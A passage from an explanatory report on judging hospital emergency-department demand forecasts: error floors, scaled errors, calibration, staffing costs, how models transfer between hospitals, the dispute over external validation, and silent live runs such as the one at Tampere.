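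Quiet periods probably account for part of the excess over the floor in the four-hourly figures. A four-hour period with only three expected admissions has a floor of 46%.

The daily error is about as low as it could be if admissions were independent. This may be partly due to rounding, but Boyle also reports that admissions levelled off while arrivals rose by about 40% over five years, possibly because the beds were full. A hospital that often runs out of beds will have steadier admissions than a Poisson distribution predicts. Tichy and colleagues describe the same effect in shops, where sales cannot exceed the stock. At such a hospital, a low error partly reflects the shortage of beds, and the number of patients who need a bed may be harder to predict.

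Boyle and colleagues also conclude that arrivals are easier to forecast than admissions, with a daily MAPE of about 7% for arrivals. Their larger hospital had about 152 arrivals a day, for which the MAPE floor is 6.5%. Arrivals seem easier to forecast mostly because there are three times as many of them as admissions.

### Demand that varies more than Poisson

Real arrivals are not fully independent. An outbreak raises many people's chances of illness at once, and a road accident can bring in several patients together. Both make the number of arrivals vary more than it would under a Poisson distribution.

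In *Forecasting emergency department arrivals using INGARCH models*, Reboredo, Barba-Queiruga and colleagues (2023) tested forecasting models at a large hospital in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. Their best model's one-day-ahead forecasts had an MAE of 24.5 patients in 2019 and 2020, when the department averaged 365 arrivals a day. That error is 6.7% of the average, almost the same percentage as at St Mary's, but it is 1.6 times the Poisson floor.

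The model estimated the variance at about 2.7 times the mean. With that much variation, the expected MAE is $0.8\sqrt{2.7\times365}$, or about 25 patients, which matches the actual error. The pandemic does not explain why the error exceeds the floor, because the model's error on its fitting data from 2015 to 2018 was also about 1.6 times the floor. Some of the excess may still be avoidable, because the model's only calendar inputs were for Mondays, weekends and winter, so it could not account for individual holidays.

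A simple extension of the Poisson formula allows for such variation. Suppose the day's true mean typically differs from the forecast by a fraction $c$. Then

$$\text{variance}=\lambda+c^2\lambda^2,\qquad \text{MAE}\approx0.8\sqrt{\lambda+c^2\lambda^2}.$$

If $c$ is 5%, the MAE is 1.06 times the Poisson floor at 50 arrivals a day, 1.22 times at 200 and 1.41 times at 400. This ratio is therefore also an imperfect way to compare hospitals, because it makes forecasts for large hospitals look worse.

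Solving for $c$ gives about 5% at St Mary's, 6% at Charing Cross, 7% in Santiago and 9% for Huang and colleagues' department. Santiago has the highest ratio of the four but not the highest $c$. The value of $c$ reflects both events that nobody could foresee and patterns that a better model would have caught, and the errors alone are not enough to separate the two.

### Scaled errors and skill

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the model's MAE in the test by the MAE of a naive forecast in the fitting period:

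$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model, test}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naive, fitting}}}.$$

The naive forecast in MASE repeats the previous value, but the same-weekday baseline suits daily arrivals better. If that baseline had an MAE of 16 in Eastbrook's fitting period, the model's MAE of 12 gives a MASE of 12/16, or 0.75. Unlike MAPE, MASE can handle hours with no arrivals.

MASE removes the effect of size if expected demand stays the same from week to week. This week's and last week's counts then each have variance $\lambda$, so their difference has variance $2\lambda$. The naive MAE is $0.8\sqrt{2\lambda}$, and a perfect forecaster has a MASE of $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, at any reasonably large hospital.

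The effect of size returns when demand changes in ways that a good model can predict. Suppose the expected count typically changes by 10% between the two days that the naive rule compares:

| Arrivals a day | Perfect forecaster's MAE | Naive MAE | Perfect forecaster's MASE | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 200 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 16.0 | 39.1 | 0.41 | 59% |

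The naive rule misses the same 10% change at every hospital, but at the small hospital chance variation mostly hides that change. A MASE of 0.63 is the best achievable score there but mediocre at the largest hospital.

MASE also depends on the fitting period. If that period includes the pandemic, the naive errors will be large, and the model will look good in a later, calmer test. A skill score avoids this problem by comparing the model and the baseline on the same days. But the same baseline rule may be harder to beat at one hospital than at another.

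It can help to compare the model's skill with the maximum achievable. If Eastbrook's arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, a perfect forecaster would have an MAE of 11.3 and beat the baseline by 4.7 patients a day. Eastbrook's model beats it by 4, which is about 85% of the possible improvement.

### Calibration of intervals

Some forecasters give an interval as well as a single number. Such a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the actual count on about 90% of days. This target is the same for hospitals of any size.

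Reboredo and colleagues checked calibration by dividing each forecast distribution into ten equally likely ranges and counting how often the actual number fell into each. With a Poisson model, too many days fell into the lowest and highest ranges. Its MAE was almost the same as that of their best model (24.58 versus 24.52), so comparing MAEs alone would have missed the problem. At 365 arrivals a day, a Poisson 95% interval runs from about 328 to 402. If the variance is 2.7 times the mean, that interval contains the actual count on only about 77% of days.

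Intervals that are calibrated at one hospital may therefore be too narrow at another, so each hospital has to check its own. A forecaster can also be calibrated without helping anyone plan, for example if it gives the same wide range every day, taken from years of past counts. The width of the interval therefore matters too, and it depends on the hospital's size. A 90% Poisson interval is about ±24 patients (11%) at 208 arrivals a day and ±17 (16%) at 106.

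### Staffing cost

Managers may care more about the consequences of the errors. A simple measure is the share of days when the forecast was close enough for the planned staff to cope. Huang and colleagues used a margin of 20 patients, which their leading models met on about 90% of days. At St Mary's, even a perfect forecaster would meet it on only about 84% of days, because 20 patients is a much smaller share of the demand there. Unlike MAPE, which favours large hospitals, a fixed margin favours small ones.

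A cost calculation can also treat forecasts that are too low as worse than those that are too high. Suppose each patient above the planned number costs 3 units and each patient fewer than planned costs 1. The cheapest plan then allows for enough arrivals that demand exceeds it on only a quarter of days. If daily arrivals are Poisson and the manager knows their mean exactly, the expected daily cost of errors is still about 18 units at a hospital averaging 200 arrivals and 9 units at one averaging 50. The cost per patient is therefore twice as high at the smaller hospital. Its higher percentage error is weak evidence that the forecaster is poor, but the hospital still needs proportionally more spare staff.

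Costs are the hardest of these measures to transfer between hospitals. Boyle reports that new forecasts reduced the daily admissions error at one hospital from 20% to 11%, equivalent to about 5 beds. At a hospital with 24 admissions a day, the same reduction would be about 2 beds. Wages and the availability of agency staff also differ between hospitals, and hospitals hire whole nurses. If one nurse can look after 10 patients, an error of 6 patients may cost nothing on one day and require an extra nurse on the next.

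## Testing the forecaster at other hospitals

Eastbrook's analyst can also use a skill score to test whether the forecaster works at Westbrook. The answer depends on how much of the forecaster Westbrook adopts. Westbrook could use the fitted model unchanged, adjust its output, refit it to local records, or use a model built from several other hospitals' records.

### Frozen, recalibrated, refitted and pooled models

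Suppose Eastbrook's model forecasts each day from the count a week earlier:

$$\hat y_t=120+0.4\,y_{t-7}$$

On an average day at Eastbrook, this gives 120 + 0.4 × 200 = 200 arrivals. At Westbrook, which averages 90, the frozen model gives 120 + 0.4 × 90 = 156, or 66 too many. The input is Westbrook's own count, but the 120 and the 0.4 still come from Eastbrook.

Some frozen models fail less badly at other hospitals, partly because of how their builders wrote them. The same-weekday baseline contains no estimated numbers, so it works the same way at every hospital. A model that forecasts Monday as 115% of the hospital's own recent average would also adjust for the difference in size.

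Recalibration keeps the frozen model but corrects its output with a straight line:

$$\hat y^{\text{new}}=a+b\,\hat y^{\text{frozen}}$$

Suppose a calendar-only model from Eastbrook forecasts 230 arrivals on Mondays and 180 on Sundays, while Westbrook averages 105 and 80 on those days. Multiplying the forecasts by $b=0.5$ and adding $a=-10$ corrects both days. The analyst estimates $a$ and $b$ from Westbrook's early records and tests the corrected forecasts on later days. This takes little data. If daily counts vary by about 10 patients around their expected values, eight weeks are enough to estimate Westbrook's average to within about 2.6 patients. But a correction with positive $b$ keeps Eastbrook's ordering of the days, so it can't move the peak from Monday to Saturday if Westbrook is busiest on Saturdays.

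A refitted method can find the Saturday peak, but it needs enough local history to estimate seasons and holidays.

A pooled model learns from several hospitals at once. To find out whether it works at a hospital it has never seen, the analyst can leave out one hospital at a time:

1. Set aside all the records from one hospital.
2. Build the model on the other hospitals' records, including the choice of inputs and settings.
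3. Forecast demand at the hospital left out, and compare the errors with the baseline's errors there.
4. Do the same for each of the other hospitals, and report every result as well as the average.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend this design, which statisticians call internal–external cross-validation. For demand forecasts, the training data from every hospital should also stop at each forecast origin. Otherwise, a neighbouring hospital's counts for January 2025 may give the model information about an outbreak that reached Westbrook in the same weeks.

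| Test at Westbrook | What the analyst estimates from Westbrook's records | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | Westbrook can install Eastbrook's model as it stands |
| Recalibrated model | The level and spread of the forecasts | Eastbrook's patterns hold at Westbrook after a simple correction |
| Refitted method | Everything | The procedure produces a useful forecaster at Westbrook |
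| Pooled model, with Westbrook left out | Nothing | A model built on these other hospitals works at one it has not seen |

Running several of these tests on the same days can show why a model failed. Suppose that at Westbrook the baseline has an MAE of 11 patients, the frozen model 66, the recalibrated model 9.6 and the refitted method 8.9. Almost all of the frozen model's error then came from having the wrong level. Eastbrook's weekday pattern held fairly well at Westbrook, and estimating everything locally reduced the error by only another 0.7 patients a day.

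### Why one hospital cannot show how much hospitals differ

Ten more years of records from Eastbrook would make its own error more certain, but they would contain no information about how the error varies from one hospital to another. For that, the analyst needs several hospitals. The formula used earlier for yearly errors applies again, with hospitals in place of years. If $k$ hospitals have a mean performance of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between them, a rough 95% range for one new hospital is

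$$m\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1k},$$

where $t$ is again a multiplier that is large when $k$ is small. With one hospital, the formula has no answer, because a single result has no standard deviation.

Suppose the forecaster's skill averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between hospitals:

| Hospitals tested | Half-width of the range | Range for a new hospital's skill |
|---|---|---|
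| 2 | 15.6$s$ | −42% to 82% |
| 5 | 3.0$s$ | 8% to 32% |
| 11 | 2.3$s$ | 11% to 29% |
| 27 | 2.1$s$ | 12% to 28% |

Results from two hospitals are almost no help in predicting the error at a third, even when the two results are close. Vollmer and colleagues found errors of 6.8% and 8.6% at their two London hospitals, and the formula turns these into a range of 7.7% ± 19.8 points for the next one. Going from two hospitals to five narrows the range greatly, but going from 11 to 27 changes it little. The range never shrinks much below ±2$s$, however many hospitals are tested, because it includes real differences between hospitals as well as uncertainty about the average.

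Some of the spread $s$ in hospitals' results is due to chance. If $s$ is 4 points and each hospital's result has a standard error of 3 points, the true differences between hospitals have a standard deviation of only about $\sqrt{4^2-3^2}$, or 2.6 points. Shorter tests have larger standard errors, so they exaggerate these differences more.

The formula assumes that performance roughly follows a bell curve across hospitals and that the tested hospitals are a random sample of the ones the analyst cares about. The second assumption is harder to satisfy because hospitals that join research projects tend to have good records and staff who can extract them. A range calculated from five teaching hospitals describes a sixth teaching hospital better than it describes a rural one.

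Such ranges can be very wide. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 65% of the number predicted. The 95% range for a new group was 23% to 189%, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether it would predict far too many deaths or far too few.

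### Refitted methods at several hospitals

Most multi-hospital studies of demand forecasting refit the method at each hospital they test. Boyle and colleagues developed their models on five years of data from two dissimilar Queensland hospitals, then tested them on 27 hospitals that handled 95% of the state's emergency visits. Forecasts were generally more accurate for urban hospitals than for regional ones, which the researchers link to the size of the counts. They conclude that access to past records is enough to generate valid forecasting tools, which suggests they fitted the forecasts to each hospital's own data.

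The data cover 95% of visits in Queensland, which largely removes the sampling problem for that state. The 27 results are weaker evidence for a hospital in Finland than their number suggests, because all the hospitals share one state's health policies and public holidays.

*Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals using feature engineering approach* tests six algorithms at 11 emergency departments in three countries. Porto and Fogliatto chose the departments for their diversity and because their data, from 2014 to 2016, are public. Each department has its own training and test periods and its own inputs, selected with a random forest. XGBoost or a neural network was the most accurate algorithm at nine of the 11.

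This is fairly good evidence that the procedure works at different kinds of department, though the main test covered only five separate weeks, or 35 days, at each one. The longer test, of forecasts up to 45 days ahead, used five periods and 225 days. The headline errors also come from the best algorithm at each department, so a hospital that decides in advance to use XGBoost would need XGBoost's results at all 11.

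Porto and Fogliatto criticise earlier research for using few departments and lacking external validation. Their own study uses more departments, but it does not test a model fitted at one department on data from another. The data are public, so someone else could run that test.

The largest test for ward beds covers most of England. In *Forecasting the Requirement for Nonelective Hospital Beds in the National Health Service* (2021), Shah, Sharma and colleagues forecast the number of beds occupied at midnight by unplanned admissions at 121 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. They fitted three standard time-series methods separately to each trust's data from April 2011 onwards, and compared them with a rule the NHS had recommended, which averages occupancy on the same weekday over the last six weeks.

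In the summer of 2016, only one of the three methods beat the rule over six weeks, with a median error of 2.45% of the trust's beds against 2.63%, a difference of about one bed at a 500-bed trust. In late winter 2017, all three beat it. The best, exponential smoothing, had a median error of 4.91% over four weeks against 8.5% for the rule, or about 25 beds against 43 at a 500-bed trust. The rule may have done so much worse in winter because an average of the last six weeks responds slowly when occupancy is changing.

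The study covered 121 trusts, which is strong evidence that the methods can run almost anywhere in the NHS. But all the trusts went through the same winter, and the study tested each one from a single starting date that winter. If February 2017 happened to suit exponential smoothing, it may have done so at many trusts at once, and adding more hospitals from the same winter would not correct for that.

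The medians also hide how much the error varies between trusts. An error of 4.91% at the median trust means that half the trusts did worse, possibly much worse. Shah and colleagues accept that models designed for one site might outperform their "national" models, but they think most hospitals lack the time and expertise to build them. They used one national procedure to fit separate models for each trust, so a trust could adopt the software on this evidence, but not another trust's coefficients.

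In *Forecasting emergency department crowding*, Hoot, Epstein and colleagues (2009) tested a simulation tool called ForecastED at five hospitals that were not involved in its development. The tool forecasts the number of people waiting, the share of beds occupied and the number of boarding patients 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours ahead. The researchers kept its assumptions unchanged but estimated its parameters at each hospital from a sliding window of recent data. They then applied a linear correction before measuring accuracy. The evaluation, described as "external" in the paper's title, therefore included both refitting and recalibration.

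Four hours ahead, the median absolute errors at the five hospitals fell within these ranges:

| Forecast | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| People waiting | 0.6 patients | 3.1 patients |
| Occupancy | 9.0% of beds | 14.5% of beds |
| Boarding patients | 0.9 patients | 2.8 patients |

These are medians, so half of the errors at each hospital were larger. The correction may also have made the errors smaller than a hospital would see in use. If the researchers estimated it from the same observations they scored, it removed any tendency to forecast too high or too low before the hospital could have known about it.

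Four of the hospitals supplied 52,560 observations each, one every ten minutes for a year, but the sample size for predicting the error at a sixth hospital is still five. If the occupancy errors follow a bell curve, the gap of 5.5 points between the lowest and highest suggests a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The expected range for the error at a new hospital is then roughly 5% to 19% of beds, much wider than the range among the five.

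A study that compares several hospitals may not include any real ones. *Forecasting Emergency Room Patient Volumes Using Extreme Gradient Boosting* (Huang, Hardin and Prakash, 2025) presents a "comparative study across hospitals" and reports "strong generalization", but it uses three simulated hospitals, with 100 days of data each, and fits a separate model to each one. Simulated hospitals differ only in the ways that someone programmed, so they cannot show how much real ones vary.

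The study may also leak the answer into the inputs. It describes one input as today's count minus yesterday's. If "today" is the day being forecast, a model can add that difference to yesterday's count, which it also has, and get that day's exact count.

### Frozen models away from home

Researchers have rarely tested a model of arrivals at a second hospital without refitting it, so the nearest evidence comes from related tasks. Australian researchers used data from 2017 and 2018 to build a model for each of 12 emergency departments, predicting how long each patient would wait. They then tested each model on 2019 patients at the other 11 departments, for a total of 132 pairings. The error was significantly higher than at the model's own department in 97 pairings, by up to 39.6 minutes, and significantly lower in 22, by up to 12.4 minutes.

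The study's results are more mixed than its conclusion that waiting-time models are not transferable. With nearly two million visits, even a difference of 0.02 minutes could be statistically significant, and the effect sizes ranged from negligible to medium. A model's error may also be larger at a new department than at its original one because waits there are harder to predict, so comparing the two errors doesn't isolate how well the model transfers.

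Error rose more than four times as often as it fell, though, which suggests that moving the models usually did some harm. If the models transferred perfectly and the departments differed only in difficulty, every rise in error from department A to department B would have a matching fall from B to A, so rises and falls would be about equally common.

A test of crowding forecasts at a large academic hospital and a rural one seems to give a clearer result. The models forecast whether an unusually large number of patients with respiratory illness would board for more than four hours. At the academic hospital, a model trained there before COVID-19 had an AUROC of 0.82 during the pandemic, while one trained on pandemic data had 0.78. A model from the rural hospital had 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In this case, changing the hospital worsened performance much more than changing the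 period.

But the rural hospital's model may have predicted poorly even where it was trained. Before the pandemic, a model trained on that hospital's own data had an AUROC of only 0.54 there. A model that barely works at its own hospital will probably fail at others too, so its failure is weak evidence about how well a good model would work elsewhere.

Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, made the most useful comparison, because they tested several ways of moving a model at the same hospitals. They used XGBoost to predict whether each emergency patient would be admitted at Boston Children's Hospital, Children's Hospital Los Angeles and South Shore Hospital, a general hospital in Massachusetts. The data covered 288,962 visits, about a year at each hospital. The AUROCs were:

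| Model | Tested in Boston | Tested in Los Angeles | Tested at South Shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the hospital's own data | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Built on all three hospitals' data | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Inputs chosen elsewhere, then refitted locally | 0.87–0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Frozen, from Boston | – | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Frozen, from Los Angeles | 0.62 | – | 0.65 |
| Frozen, from South Shore | 0.64 | 0.62 | – |

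Refitting recovered nearly all the performance that the frozen models lost. The researchers call the refitted version "calibrated", but it is a new model, estimated at one hospital from the 20 inputs that were most useful at another, rather than an existing model with corrected output. The result supports the claim that a method can transfer between hospitals, and it suggests that the choice of inputs can too.

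Barak-Corren and colleagues point out that the loss was smaller when they moved a model from the children's hospital in Boston to the one in Los Angeles. But moving a model from Los Angeles to Boston gave 0.62, one of the two worst results in the table, so having similar patients does not ensure that a model will transfer well. The Los Angeles model may have relied on inputs that mean something different in Boston, or that staff there record less often.

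Their earlier work contains examples of such inputs. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission, because staff there included calcium in a routine set of tests for the sickest patients. At another, patients were more likely to be admitted if staff had measured their height, because staff did so almost only for people who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. That pattern disappears at hospitals where nurses measure everyone's height.

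As in Perth, a model can have a high AUROC and still predict the wrong number of admissions, which matters for bed planning. The admission rate was 26.9% at South Shore but 7.9% in Los Angeles, which had about 239 visits a day. A model that kept South Shore's average rate would predict about 64 admissions a day in Los Angeles instead of 19, even if it ranked the patients perfectly.

A frozen model may also be impossible to run at another hospital that doesn't record the same inputs. Barak-Corren and colleagues mention an early-warning score that only some children's hospitals record. They also found that matching equivalent inputs was time-consuming, even between just three hospitals. Arrivals forecasters that use only dates and past counts largely avoid these problems, so they should be easier to move to another hospital.

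### Pooled and pretrained models

Barak-Corren and colleagues trained one model on data from all three hospitals, so it had already learned from any hospital where they tested it. Its AUROCs therefore support using a shared model at those three hospitals, but they do not show how well it would perform at a fourth.

The Australian waiting-time researchers built pooled models on departments in Victoria and tested them on later patients, both in Victoria and at two Queensland departments left out of the training data. The median absolute error of the linear regression was 32.2 minutes in Victoria and 36.1 in Queensland, while that of the elastic net was between 42 and 43 minutes in both. The pooled models' accuracy was reasonably similar in the two states, but two departments are too few to estimate the range of errors to expect at another. At individual departments, the pooled models were generally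 less accurate than locally built ones.

Pretrained time-series models extend pooling to large and varied collections of series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, describes "zero-shot" forecasting, in which such a model forecasts a new series from its observed history without re-estimating any parameters. A hospital would give the model its own counts as input. In the benchmark results that the review cites, three pretrained models had a lower average error than every statistical or neural baseline listed.

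An average over many kinds of series says little about any one hospital. Poursoltan and colleagues tested TimesFM at their two San Diego departments, La Jolla and Hillcrest, from July to October 2024. They compared it with a moving average and with a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts boarding, surgery and hospital occupancy together from their past values, which they refitted every day. The RMSEs for boarding patients were:

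| Model | La Jolla, 1 day ahead | La Jolla, 4 days ahead | Hillcrest, 1 day ahead | Hillcrest, 4 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week moving average | 14.85 | 14.85 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| TimesFM | 14.54 | 16.88 | 5.71 | 6.00 |
| TimesFM with local inputs | 8.66 | 13.37 | 5.05 | 6.38 |
| Vector autoregression | 8.76 | 12.62 | 5.09 | 5.91 |

Without any local fitting, TimesFM beat the moving average at Hillcrest, and its forecasts four days ahead were close to the vector autoregression's in accuracy. At La Jolla, it was barely better than the moving average one day ahead and clearly worse four days ahead. Both departments belong to the same health system, so even results from a hospital in the same system can be a poor guide to how well a frozen model will do.

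Adding local inputs such as planned operations lowered the error of TimesFM's one-day-ahead forecasts at La Jolla by 40%. This suggests that the pretrained model handled time series adequately in general but lacked information about the hospital. A department whose history is too short to fit its own model could reasonably try a pretrained one, as long as it first compares the forecasts with a simple baseline.

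### Why arrivals may move more easily than occupancy

Local inputs helped so much at La Jolla because boarding there has local causes. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that clinics refer many of its emergency patients, so arrivals differ between weekdays and weekends, and that surgical patients fill a large share of the beds. At Hillcrest, most patients come on their own and there is less surgery. A boarding forecast has to account for both referrals and surgery, but of the two, only referrals matter for forecasting arrivals.

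Over a long period, occupancy follows a simple formula:

$$\text{average number present}=\text{arrivals per hour}\times\text{average stay in hours}.$$

If Eastbrook's 200 daily patients stay four hours on average, about 33 are present at a typical moment. If Westbrook's 90 stay six hours on average, about 23 are present. An analyst who scaled Eastbrook's occupancy forecast down to match Westbrook's arrivals would predict only 15 patients there.

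Two of Barak-Corren and colleagues' hospitals, Los Angeles and South Shore, had almost the same number of visits, 239 and 245 a day, but their median stays were 2.4 and 5.0 hours. By the formula, South Shore would have about twice as many patients present as Los Angeles. This is approximate because the formula needs the average stay, and a few very long stays can raise an average well above the median.

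Hospital rules directly affect length of stay. If one hospital discharges most ward patients before noon and another waits for an evening ward round, only the first frees those beds for the afternoon's admissions. The two hospitals could therefore have very different peaks in bed occupancy even with identical arrivals.

Boarding is even harder to forecast at another hospital, because it begins only when the beds run out. Suppose 44 emergency patients need a bed at each of two hospitals. At the first, which has 50 free beds, nobody boards, and three extra patients make no difference. At the second, which has 40 free beds, four people board, and three extra patients raise the number to seven. A model fitted to the first hospital's history would have no examples of boarding rising with the number of patients.

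Hoot and colleagues' results fit this account. After local estimation, ForecastED predicted the number waiting and occupancy about as reliably at the five new hospitals as at the original one, but it predicted boarding less reliably at four of the five. In the NHS study, Shah and colleagues tried separate forecasts for trusts that did not reach 95% occupancy. This improved the winter forecasts and made little difference in summer, as one would expect if full hospitals behave differently mainly when beds are scarce.

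The argument that arrivals models transfer between hospitals more easily than occupancy models still rests more on how hospitals work than on direct tests. None of these studies tested both kinds of model across the same hospitals without refitting them, which would settle the question. Arrivals also have local causes, such as the opening hours of nearby clinics, so an arrivals model may transfer more easily and still forecast poorly at a new hospital.

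### The dispute over external validation

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give tests at other hospitals. The traditional view is that a model must be tested there before it is used. Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014) write in *External validation of multivariable prediction models* that it is essential to evaluate a prediction model on data that were not used to develop it before considering its use. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also stress external validation as a way to estimate how machine-learning models will perform in varied real-world settings.

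Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, want to replace external validation with "recurring local validation", in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and keeps testing it afterwards. They argue that success at one outside hospital neither guarantees success at the next nor shows that a model is clinically useful. Patient data differ between places and change over time, so a fixed model's performance is unstable. They add that hospitals can now update and monitor their own models often, which weakens the case for judging one fixed version.

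A shorter version of the argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that external validation often becomes the final test by default, because researchers rarely carry out the studies of a model's usefulness in real care that should follow it. Futoma, Simons and colleagues, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, object that demanding models that work everywhere can lead people to overlook ones that would be useful in a particular place.

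Part of this dispute is about terminology. Collins and colleagues also count a test on later records from the same hospital as external validation. Youssef and colleagues would call that test local validation, and they would also want it done. Both sides would reject a forecaster scored only on its own training data.

They disagree about what a good result at another hospital shows. The sceptics are right about a single test, because if Eastbrook's frozen model has a skill of 20% at Westbrook, the between-hospital formula gives no useful range for a third hospital. Van Calster and colleagues go further, arguing that even good results from tens of varied locations would not guarantee that a model works at a new one, and that nobody knows how populations will change. They recommend a local validation study before a hospital starts using any model.

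They also question journals that require every paper on a new model to include an external validation. A researcher with access to three outside hospitals could report only the best result. Readers may then take the word "validated" as a sign of approval, a mistake that *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* also warns against.

The best argument for testing at other hospitals is that it can show what a model has learned. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC (also called the c-statistic) of 0.78 on held-out images. When the researchers compared patients who were alike in characteristics such as age, sex and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had mostly learned which patients went to which scanner. A test at a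 hospital with one scanner would have exposed this, but a held-out test drawn from the same collection of images could not.

The reply has limits for demand forecasts, because a test at Westbrook cannot show which of Eastbrook's local patterns are useful and which are accidental. Such a test can also make a sound model look bad. Van Calster and colleagues cite an assessment of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes it harder for any model to rank them by risk. To tell a bad model from a hard task, an analyst needs to compare the original model with one fitted at the new hospital.

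Outside tests also matter to anyone deciding whether to adopt a forecaster. A hospital choosing between two commercial products cannot run both for years before deciding. Suppose that a frozen model has been tested at many hospitals like Westbrook, with an average skill of 20% and true differences between hospitals of 5 points. Westbrook then runs its own eight-week test, which has a standard error of 10 points, and finds no skill at all. The formula used earlier to shrink holiday effects gives the local result a weight of

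$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+10^2}=0.2,$$

so the best estimate of the skill at Westbrook is still 16%. If the local test lasts two years and has a standard error of 3 points, its weight rises to about 0.74 and the estimate falls to about 5%.

The right balance between outside and local evidence therefore depends on how much local data a hospital has and how much similar hospitals differ. Outside results help most at the beginning, and local results should take over as they accumulate, which is close to what Youssef and colleagues propose. This only works if the outside tests cover many hospitals, because with one or two, the 5 points in the calculation would be a guess.

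### What a hospital building only for itself needs

Sperrin and colleagues think such a hospital gains little from testing its model elsewhere, and this is true of Eastbrook. However the frozen model performed at Westbrook, Eastbrook would still need to keep testing it on Eastbrook's later records, against Eastbrook's own baseline.

Results from other hospitals can still help Eastbrook choose a method. If a refitted procedure has beaten a same-weekday baseline at 27 hospitals, it is a sensible first candidate. Eastbrook may then need to try fewer alternatives on its own data, which reduces the risk of choosing one that did best by chance. A method that has worked at only one hospital deserves more suspicion, even if its published error is lower.

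Sharing records with other hospitals may improve a forecaster less than expected. Barak-Corren and colleagues found that the model built on all three hospitals' data was no better, to two decimal places, than the local model at any of them. Each hospital had at least 76,000 visits to train on. A hospital with a short or disrupted history has more to gain from pooling, especially for rare events such as Christmas, but it should still test the pooled model on later days from its own records.

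If Eastbrook merged with Westbrook or moved its emergency department across the city, its old records would no longer reflect its neighbours, patients and beds. The analyst could treat the change as a transfer to another hospital, starting with the recalibrated model and refitting it once there is enough new data. Evidence about how well the method works elsewhere would then matter to Eastbrook, even if it had never intended to share its forecaster.

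## Running the forecaster live

Even a model refitted to Eastbrook's latest records has only ever worked from data that an analyst extracted after the event. In daily use, it depends on live data, and someone has to decide what to do about each forecast. A hospital can introduce a forecaster in four stages:

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it adds to a backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Locked forecasts | Stores each forecast, with the time, before anyone knows the outcome | Nobody can revise a forecast or pick a model with hindsight |
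| Silent run | Runs the forecaster on live data but hides the results from staff | The effects of late data, outages and changed data formats |
| Use by staff | Shows the forecasts to the people who plan beds and rotas | Whether they read the forecasts and can act on them |
| Controlled comparison | Compares care with and without the forecasts | Whether waits, boarding or costs improve |

### Locked forecasts and silent runs

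Eastbrook should store each forecast with the time it became available, the model version and a copy of the inputs, in a file that analysts can add to but not edit. If a forecast doesn't arrive, the file should show a gap.

The analyst can use the stored forecasts to find out why live results differ from the backtest. Suppose the model's MAE was 12 patients in the backtest and 14 in its first live months. The analyst reruns the same model for the same live days using the corrected records, and the MAE is 12.5. Late or incomplete data therefore added 1.5 patients to the error, and the new period added the other 0.5. In this case, Eastbrook would gain more from a faster data feed than from refitting the model.

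Performance can fall much further than this on live data. *The silent trial* describes a silent run of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC (another name for AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk) fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the live data differed from the earlier data in the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. A forecaster that uses only dates and counts has fewer inputs to go wrong, but a change in how the hospital exports its counts could have a similar effect.

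Eight weeks should expose most faults of this kind but give only a rough measure of accuracy. Eastbrook's MAE of 12 would have a 95% interval of about ±2.4 patients even if the daily errors were independent. There is also no standard for what a silent run should include. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers use the term.

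A model described as "real-time" may never have run live. In *Crowding in real-time*, Schippers, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) forecast crowding an hour ahead at a hospital in Dordrecht, in the Netherlands, but tested their model only on records from 2023. They tried to limit its inputs to data that the hospital's systems routinely hold, so they dropped the number of boarding patients, because staff did not reliably record when they had decided to admit someone, and bed occupancy, because the records did not distinguish patients in beds from patients in the waiting room. The crowding score they used for comparison was missing 5.87% of the time because of connection problems.

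### Five months at Tampere University Hospital

In *Early Warning Software for Emergency Department Crowding*, Tuominen, Koivistoinen and colleagues (2023) ran a forecaster live at Tampere from 15 January to 26 May 2022. Every hour, their software used three versions of Holt–Winters to forecast arrivals and occupancy for each of the next 24 hours, and stored the results. The team built a simple display for debugging and left a pilot with staff for later, so this was in effect a silent run.

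Of the 3,145 hours in the study, the software lost 397 (12.6%) to a credentials fault, which stopped it for two weeks in February and three days in April. Each model lost another 82 to 108 hours, or about 3%, to memory faults. The hospital's data arrived without gaps, so all the losses came from the forecasting software, and a backtest would have missed them.

The published accuracy figures cover only the hours when the software worked. A hospital also needs a figure that includes the failures. Suppose Eastbrook's forecaster fails on 15% of days, and staff then use the same-weekday baseline. With MAEs of 12 and 16, the combined error is

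$$0.85\times12+0.15\times16=12.6\text{ patients},$$

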